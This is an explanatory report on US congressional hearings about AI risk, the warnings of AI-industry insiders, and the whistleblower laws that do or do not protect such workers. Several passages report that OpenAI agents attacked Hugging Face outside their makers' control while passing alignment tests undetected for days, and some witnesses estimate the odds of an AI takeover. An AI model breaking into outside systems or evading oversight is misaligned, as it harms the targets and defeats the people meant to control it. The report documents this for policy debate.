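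Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that this was the "most AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever held. Clark was only partly responsible for that, since Krishnamoorthi had brought up rogue AI before any witness spoke, and another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, warned at greater length about losing control of superintelligent systems. Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and did not work for a frontier company.

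Not everyone who took AGI seriously favoured caution. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, thought that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and that the United States should therefore pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would lose the race. Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist on the panel, told Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

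Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement on military AI, something like the Geneva Conventions. He was much more worried about China than about whether Americans would follow such rules. He and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, also asked about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Clark preferred a federal law but wanted states to still be able to act if Congress failed to pass one.

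Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) kept to the same theme in December, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. By then Anthropic had reported a large espionage campaign that used AI, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify about the campaign on December 17, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025). By contrast, when Saunders warned senators about AI and cyberattacks in 2024, none of them asked about it.

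### Children in virtual reality

On September 9, 2025, almost a year after Toner and Saunders testified, the same Senate subcommittee heard from two former Meta researchers about children who use virtual reality headsets. Blackburn was now the subcommittee's chair and Klobuchar its ranking member.

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage both described work they had done themselves at Meta. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025), who left in 2024 after six years at the company, accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to its users. He thanked five other current and former employees who had joined in the disclosure. In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) wrote that her four years there, including a period leading research on young people's safety in virtual reality, had convinced her that Meta was uninterested in its users' safety.

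Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever responded in the Washington Post to allegations that included the deletion of data on child grooming. Blackburn later asked Sattizahn in writing whether Meta's answers to the newspaper had been truthful. Sattizahn (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that they were "dishonest, at best". Meta's own research records would be the best way to settle the dispute, since it is about what the company did with them.

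Senators of both parties sided with the witnesses. They accused Meta of covering up the sexual exploitation of children on its virtual reality platform, according to *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (Roll Call, 2025). Before the hearing, Blackburn held a press conference with Klobuchar, Blumenthal, the Florida Republican Ashley Moody and two parents whose children had died after being exposed to harms on social media, according to *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Suppressing Child Safety Research Following Whistleblower Allegations* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, thanked the witnesses and called for new laws on transparency and accountability in *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

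A week later, Blackburn and colleagues from both parties demanded Meta's internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, and its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). No senator had asked Saunders for anything that specific at the 2024 hearing.

Sattizahn and Savage described a problem that also worries critics of AI companies, which is that the company selling a product also pays for the research into its dangers and decides who sees the results. Their account was not mainly about AI and did not concern catastrophic risk. If it is right, Meta hid findings, which goes further than anything the 2024 witnesses alleged about OpenAI, where they complained that safety tests were rushed.

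### What happened to the catastrophic-risk message

The hearings shifted towards China and children for several reasons. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, so new chairs chose the hearings. Hawley moved to the crime subcommittee, and Blackburn, who had long worked on children's online safety, took over the technology subcommittee. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same month, which convinced many in Congress that the American lead was small.

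Harm to children was also an easier subject for legislators. Witnesses could describe cases that had already happened, grieving parents could stand beside the senators, and bills were ready to support. Blumenthal and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act had passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 before it failed in the House. Senators who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe had only a forecast of harm and an outline of legislation from 2023.

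As the hearings shifted to children, catastrophic risk dropped out. Discussion of China still involved extremely powerful AI but led to a different conclusion about it. In 2024 Toner and Saunders argued that if AGI might be close, outsiders should inspect the companies building it. A year later Torres treated the same possibility as a reason to build it first. In both the House hearings with Toner and Clark, members spent much of their time on how to protect American AI companies from thieves and competitors, and far less on how to check those companies' own conduct.

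Still, the China hearings brought the warning to people who might never have attended a hearing on AI safety. Dunn and Johnson took Clark's testimony seriously, and the setting let a Republican worry about AI without seeming hostile to American industry. But members could easily come away thinking the main danger was foreign.

Toner tried to correct this when she appeared before the full Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. The hearing was again about Chinese theft, and she spent much of her testimony on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. But she also gave Hawley a blunter warning than she had at the hearing on AI safety. She told him that, as things stood, the winner of any AI race between the United States and China "is the AI", according to CSET (2026). She added that she wanted American companies to stay ahead, but that this would be no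 benefit if AI ended up "overrunning the entire planet".

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly, and that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

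Although some reports called him a safety researcher, Lau and colleagues described his work as pretraining, the stage at which a company first trains a model on huge amounts of data. He had therefore helped build the systems he was warning about, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone whose job was to find problems.

The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A view may last only a second, so the count is a poor measure of how many people Coxon persuaded, but the post drew far more attention than any of the hearings had. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon said he had not been hoping for a big response and thought the reaction showed that the time was right.

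He was probably right about the timing. He offered no documents and reported no new incident, and his message was much the same as the one Saunders gave the Senate in 2024. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, so readers now had a real example of an AI system escaping its makers' control.

Within hours, his colleague Evan Hubinger posted that he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than people. Two more Anthropic researchers then expressed similar concern. Unlike the witnesses of 2024, all three were still employees.

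Lawmakers responded quickly. Hawley quoted a figure from the three researchers' posts when he opened his investigation of OpenAI that week. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, urged lawmakers to "act urgently" on AI, according to a headline ABC News ran beside its interview with Coxon. The News International credited Coxon with bringing the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune together with Klobuchar behind a bill on catastrophic risk. He may have encouraged them, but they had probably already been talking, since the report appeared only days after he resigned and senators from opposing sides seldom agree on a bill that fast.

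Anthropic's most visible response was Amodei's essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, which Coxon called "a substantial step" towards what he wanted. On September 29, President Trump signed a safety accord with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies, though he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. The accord relied on the companies to police themselves. It followed both Coxon's post and several disclosures about agents breaking into outside systems, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

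### The New York City Council hearing

On October 5, 2026, Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the council considered a package of AI bills. She called all 51 members to the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, appeared under subpoenas, which the council rarely issues.

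*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon told them humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Hubinger's, because he was talking about extinction within ten years, and people could lose control of AI without dying out. All three are personal judgements, useful mainly for showing how worried some of the people closest to the technology are.

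The witnesses' accounts of their own work were more useful. Coxon said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to automate his own job. He said AI was writing most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". If so, a flaw or sabotage by a model could get into the next generation of systems unnoticed. Coxon had left only the month before, so his knowledge was much more recent than Toner's or Saunders's had been when they testified.

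Turner described trying to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of suggested contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives who, by Turner's account, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner named the people involved, so others can check his account. It is about military use of AI more than loss of control, but it is a clear example of an employee raising concerns through the proper channels without effect.

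Kokotajlo drew mostly on what OpenAI had disclosed since he left. He said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, and that OpenAI still took days to discover what they were doing. He thought companies were unusually likely to believe they had solved a safety problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". His example supports this, because a test that dangerous agents can pass gives a company false confidence.

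Menin's hearing also brought in the companies along with their critics, which the Senate's had not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already accepted. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied to its requests. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff.

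Gioino reported that none of the four companies could say how big the risk was. That may have been an honest answer, since Toner had told the Senate two years earlier that there was no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was. But the answer is awkward for companies that decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release.

A city has much less power over these companies than Congress does, and the states and the federal government still handle most AI regulation. The council's bills were nonetheless fairly ambitious. One would require independent validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city, and another would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in certain circumstances. Menin's own bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports.

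## What protects an AI employee who warns Congress?

At the September 2024 hearing, Toner told Blumenthal that many of the practices that worry AI insiders are legal, so it was "very unclear" whether existing whistleblower protections applied, according to Hendrix's transcript. In December 2026, no federal law generally stopped a private company from firing someone who told Congress about a legal but dangerous AI practice. New York law forbids such firings, and California law might, but only for some employees and some dangers.

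Saunders said it was hard for an employee to know which parts of the government understood a particular problem and could act on it. Mitchell said companies told their staff nothing about whistleblowing, so it was "you and you alone" against a rich company whose lawyers were waiting for a mistake. She suggested covering whistleblowing when new employees start.

Toner added that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Conversely, if a legislature sets new requirements for AI companies, an ordinary whistleblower law starts to protect people who report violations of them, even if that law doesn't change. California has since shown that this can make a significant difference.

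### Federal law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Laws for private-sector staff generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a government body about it.

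Securities law gives private-sector employees the most protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud or violations of SEC rules, including to any member or committee of Congress. A warning about safety is covered only if it also reports suspected fraud or a violation of those rules. The Act covers Google's parent company and Meta, but OpenAI was privately held when Saunders worked there.

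The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, but it protects only people who report to the SEC. Those whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money. The SEC rule at issue in the OpenAI whistleblowers' 2024 complaint also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower payments. But the rule applies only to communication with the SEC, so a contract that stopped an engineer from telling a senator about biological weapons wouldn't violate it.

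A safety problem can also become a securities law issue if a company misleads investors about its tests. But the employee would have to decide whether it had before speaking, and Toner said nobody wants to make that guess.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a different risk, that the company will sue. It gives people, including contractors, immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A private briefing for Senate staff could qualify, but testimony at a televised hearing would not be in confidence. The immunity doesn't stop a company from firing anyone, and it doesn't cover people who don't suspect that a law has been broken.

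### Volunteering and testifying under subpoena

A congressional committee can invite an insider to testify or issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. The choice matters most to people who have signed confidentiality agreements. Anyone who defies a congressional subpoena risks prosecution and up to a year in jail, so a witness who obeys one can argue, if sued, that the law required the testimony. Courts are generally reluctant to enforce a private contract against compelled testimony, and many contracts exempt it. A volunteer has a weaker defence, so committees sometimes send a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who is willing to talk.

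In 2024 the senators did not try to compel Toner to breach her confidentiality obligations, and Blumenthal told her he was "very respectful" of the limits on what she could say publicly. Wynn-Williams took a bigger risk in 2025, when she testified despite the arbitrator's order against her.

A subpoena to testify before Congress does not protect an employee's job. Obstructing a congressional inquiry with threats or force is a federal crime, but a prosecutor has to bring the case, and the employee gains no right to sue for reinstatement. Apart from Sarbanes-Oxley and some industry-specific federal laws, private-sector witnesses have to rely on state law for protection.

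### California's SB 53

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report suspected lawbreaking to a manager or a government agency. It also protects employees who testify about lawbreaking before a public body holding a hearing, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. But it doesn't cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

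SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, partly fills the second gap. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep training bigger models.

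SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the enacted text from the California Legislature, a company may not punish such a person for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
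- The company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. As LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify. Neither does a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to do it.

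Under SB 53, the employee may report to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The attorney general is therefore a safer choice, and can pass the report to the federal government. SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who go to the press or post on X.

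Section 1102.5 still protects staff who are not covered employees, and Toner's point about other rules matters here. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. All developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. An employee in any job who suspects that a company has broken these rules can now report it to a government agency and be protected against retaliation.

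Saunders, for example, claimed that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. The weak access controls he described broke no AI law in 2024. Frameworks must now describe how a company secures the weights of unreleased models, so if OpenAI's security fell short of its description today, any of its employees in California could report that as a violation. Reporting it as a catastrophic risk would be harder, because the employee would need grounds to think a theft could lead to one of the disasters on the list.

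### What the late amendments removed

Critics said late amendments had weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that the amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and reduced the safeguards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed contractors from the whistleblower section and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million.

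According to another analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill protected an "employee" who reported a critical risk, even if the person's job didn't involve managing risk. It also protected reports that a developer had made false or misleading statements about such risks. The final law makes many of those statements illegal, except ones that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so most reports of them are still protected. The loss of protection for contractors is more serious, because AI companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, and they may be the first to see a problem.

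SB 53 protects warnings that California law did not protect before, so "illusion" seems too strong. But nobody knows how many people it covers, so a nervous employee has little reason to be the test case. LawAI thinks courts could read "covered employee" to include anyone who works on information security, or to mean only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

Employees who sue have a fairly good chance of overcoming the company's initial defense. They need to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue above $500 million, so any real deterrent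 has to come from damages and bad publicity.

### New York

New York's protection is broader and not specific to AI. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers current and former employees and individual independent contractors. It protects those who report a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law lists Congress, its members and their staff among the public bodies that can receive a report.

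To be protected, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem, before going to a public body. The employee can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The requirement also doesn't apply to someone who gives information to a public body that is already investigating the practice, or testifies before it. An AI worker who writes to a senator unprompted may therefore have to warn the company first, while one who answers questions at a hearing on the same subject does not.

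Section 740 is most useful to people who work in New York, and many frontier AI staff work elsewhere. The law also gives employers a defence if they acted for other reasons, and lets a court order an employee who brings a baseless claim to pay the employer's legal costs.

New York nearly added whistleblower protections specifically for AI workers. The first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, forbade retaliation against employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. The final version of March 2026 removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The removal matters less because section 740 remains in force and already covers many of the same people.

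From January 1, 2027, an AI company that breaks its published safety framework will be violating the law in New York too. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Workers will then be able to point to a specific duty instead of arguing about how dangerous a model is.

New York has also told AI workers whom to contact, as Saunders had asked the federal government to do. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James urged them to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported that she set up an AI enforcement unit two months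 later.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and people who help them report. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

But it mainly protects reports of breaches of EU law, and the reports have to go to the employer or to European authorities. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could rely on it when reporting a suspected violation of the AI Act to a regulator. It was not written to protect that employee for telling a US senator, and it is unlikely to help someone in San Francisco.

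### One unfinished test, two workers

Suppose an AI company announces that it won't release a new model until it has finished testing whether the model can help people make biological weapons. It then releases the model with the test half done. An employee running the test and an independent contractor helping with it find out, and each writes to a senator. The promise was in a blog post, not in the company's published framework. Assume the company meant the promise when it made it, its other reports are accurate, and it has broken no law.

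| Law | Employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Securities laws | No, unless the company seems to have misled investors | No, unless the company seems to have misled investors |
| Trade-secret immunity | No, without a suspected violation | No, without a suspected violation |
| California section 1102.5 | No, without a suspected violation | No |
| SB 53 | Possibly | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
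| EU directive | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In California, SB 53 offers the employee her best chance of protection. Running the test probably makes her a covered employee, but an unfinished test is not in itself a danger. She would have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk if the completed half showed the model giving expert-level help with a pathogen. If it showed nothing alarming, she could report only a broken promise. A court might also decide that a senator isn't a "federal authority". The contractor has no protection unless a court accepts that long, full-time work for one company effectively made him an employee.

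Both workers have a much better case in New York, though they would still need some evidence of danger. They would normally have to complain to a supervisor first, but if managers had knowingly released the model early, the workers could argue that the company already knew about the problem and was not going to fix it.

Neither state gives much protection to an outside testing company hired by a developer. The developer could retaliate by no longer using the company, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

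If the promise were instead in the published framework of a large developer, releasing the model early would violate California law. The employee could report the violation to a state or federal agency without having to show that anyone was in danger, and so could a colleague in marketing who found out. The contractor in California would still have no protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the proposed federal remedy, would protect reports of a danger even where no law has been broken.

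### Company reporting channels

Companies have their own reporting policies, such as the one behind OpenAI's Integrity Line. These are useful, but the company can change them, and an employee may not be able to enforce them in court.

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. According to Tech Policy Press, a company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The company must also inform covered employees of their rights, which partly addresses Mitchell's complaint that nobody tells staff how to blow the whistle.

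The law requires the reporting channel to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word, so a company could have it run by its own lawyers, who owe their loyalty to the company. If only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of "reasonable cause to believe" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore follow the procedure and still lose their job if the company identified them.

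### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore of the news site Futurism, who cited the Wall Street Journal. Sayidali and colleagues add that Beiermeister had raised concerns about child safety and that OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections.

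OpenAI told her it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the ...".

The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. A company has to deal with a credible complaint of discrimination whatever the accused person has said about a product, though it might also use the complaint as a pretext to get rid of a critic. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to see the complaint, the investigation's findings and what managers wrote to each other before they decided, all of which OpenAI holds.

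California's burden-of-proof rules could help someone in her position, but only after she had shown that she made a legally protected report. An objection to sexual content in a chatbot is not a warning about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, so she would probably have to show that she had reasonable cause to think the launch would break some other law, such as one protecting children. Without that, California's whistleblower laws would probably not have stopped OpenAI from firing her, even if her objection was the real reason.

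## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar employers in the United States from punishing workers who tell Congress, a regulator or a manager about a serious danger from AI, even if the employer has broken no law. It would also protect workers who report that someone could steal an advanced AI system. It would not protect people who go to the press. The bill contains no fines, and it is unclear whether a worker could recover lost equity under it. Chuck Grassley introduced it in the Senate as S. 1792 in May 2025. By early December 2026, neither chamber had voted on it.

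### What a worker could report

The text of the bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

Under the bill, an AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or other means. "Emerging" means roughly as capable as the best systems of its time, or better. A lapse counts even if it breaks no law, endangers no one and has not led to a theft. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken GPT-4 fits this definition almost exactly.

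Under the bill, an AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second category is the biggest change to current law because it covers conduct that is dangerous but legal. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify and does not limit protection to staff who work on risk.

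Read strictly, the bill defines the violation as the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If an engineer discovers that a model can plan a devastating cyberattack and writes to a senator the same afternoon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. The bill does not require her to tell a manager first, but doing so would strengthen her case.

The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover a bank or hospital that uses the technology, and it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. The definition excludes common products with some AI inside, such as word processors and map apps.

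### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Former staff need protection because a company can blacklist people after they leave. Company directors are not normally employees or contractors, so the bill would probably not protect someone in Helen Toner's position at OpenAI.

A report counts if it goes to one of these recipients:

- the attorney general or the "appropriate regulatory official"
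- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or a colleague whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct

The bill would also protect people who testify or help in an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department or a regulator. A witness who volunteers would have the same job protection as one who obeys a subpoena.

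The bill would protect a worker who turns out to be wrong, as long as the worker "reasonably believes" there is a vulnerability or violation. Courts usually take those words to mean that the worker really believed it and that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have believed it too. The second requirement makes the standard stricter than good faith, which is how supporters sometimes describe it, as does Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

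If the bill had been law, it would have treated the warnings of the past few years quite differently from one another.

| Warning | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Saunders tells senators that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| Saunders gives a 10 percent chance of a catastrophically dangerous system | Probably not on its own, because a forecast is not a specific danger |
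| Two OpenAI employees email executives about poor monitoring of new models | Yes, if they reasonably saw a substantial and specific danger |
| Ryan Beiermeister objects to sexual content in ChatGPT | Only if she reasonably saw such a danger, for example to children, or a breach of federal law |
| Jacob Coxon posts on X | No |
| Alex Turner testifies to the New York City Council | Probably not, since a city council is neither Congress nor a regulator |

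### One complaint, from disclosure to judgment

Suppose the bill becomes law, and an employee is halfway through testing whether a model can help people make biological weapons when her company releases it early. In her tests so far, the model has given expert-level help with a pathogen. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then writes to a senator. The company fires her on March 1, 2027.

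1. She files a complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from a law that protects airline workers, which allows 90 days from the retaliation, so her deadline is May 30. She files on April 1.
2. The department notifies the company and anyone else she has named, then investigates. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53: once she shows that her warning contributed to the firing, the company has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If the investigators find reasonable cause to believe her, the department can order the company to take her back while the case continues.
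3. If the department has made no final decision after 180 days, she can sue in federal court from September 28, provided she did not cause the delay in bad faith. Either side can ask for a jury.
4. She wins in March 2029. The court orders the company to reinstate her with the seniority she would have had, and to pay twice her lost wages with interest. It also awards compensatory damages, which include her legal costs and reasonable lawyers' fees.

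None of this procedure is very new. National Law Review points out that the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations, already allows federal lawsuits and jury trials. It adds that Congress has passed such whistleblower laws unanimously or without controversy.

Under the bill, workers must complain to the Department of Labor before they can sue, and those who miss the 90-day deadline for that complaint could lose the chance to sue. The lawsuit has separate limits of six years from the retaliation and three years from when the worker learned the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792* gives workers "up to 10 years to bring a claim", and a worker who relied on that figure could miss the 90-day deadline.

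The size of the award depends heavily on whether back pay includes equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For an engineer who earned that much and was out of work for two years, double back pay would be about $1.1 million without equity and $2.2 million with it. The bill does not mention equity. Courts have sometimes awarded it as damages, but one recently held that stock options are not wages.

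### Contracts and arbitration

Under the bill, no contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive a worker's rights. This includes agreements that require arbitration before the worker can seek relief. OpenAI dropped its harshest exit terms in 2024, but *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that the company's promise did not change the law that had let it propose them. Any other AI company could still propose such terms.

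The provision might have helped Sarah Wynn-Williams a little, because she could have argued that her contract with Meta did not override her right to tell senators about an AI violation. But most of her allegations concerned censorship and user data.

The bill would not stop a company from writing such a contract. Sayidali and colleagues think this is a serious weakness, because an employee deciding whether to speak may not know that the contract is unenforceable. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would uphold them. They would copy the SEC rule that makes imposing a silencing agreement an offence in itself. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

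This is a good argument, and the silence of most people who left OpenAI before its exit contract became public supports it.

### The sponsors and their reasons

Grassley's original cosponsors were three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. A Michigan Democrat joined later. Schatz had signed the senators' letter to Sam Altman in July 2024, and Klobuchar, Blackburn and Hawley had questioned the insiders that September.

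Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced *H. R. 3460* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on the same day, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as a cosponsor. By March 2026 the bill had six more cosponsors, according to BillTrack50: the Democrats Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, Josh Harder, Mike Levin and Eugene Vindman, and the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China.

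The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Grassley said in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, that too many people in AI felt unable to speak up, and that whistleblowers could help Congress keep pace with the industry. He later said AI whistleblowers had come to him directly, according to his office. Schatz wanted to know about the risks of a technology developing at "breakneck speed".

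Senator Chris Coons was worried that technology companies knew far more about the harms of their products than regulators, researchers or the public did. His office's announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), connected the bill to his earlier Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which has a similar aim. Neither announcement quotes Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley or Lieu.

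Obernolte called protecting people who report security vulnerabilities "a matter of national security". He was also, according to Bullock and Arnold, the driving force behind a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI. His support for the bill shows that a member of Congress can want few rules for AI companies and still want their employees to be able to warn the government. The two positions are easier to combine because the bill sets no rules for how companies build or release models.

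Six advocacy groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced, including the National Whistleblower Center, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025), published by the National Whistleblower Center, quotes the center's chairman, Stephen Kohn, calling insiders "the heart and soul of accountability". Kohn knows the subject well but is not neutral, since his law firm represents whistleblowers, including those who complained to the SEC about OpenAI.

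### Is "substantial and specific danger" too vague?

An employer could reasonably worry that almost anything about AI might count as a danger. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have for decades been protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger. Courts in those cases have considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. Bullock and Arnold add that railway workers have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions. They expect that highly speculative fears about the future will probably not qualify.

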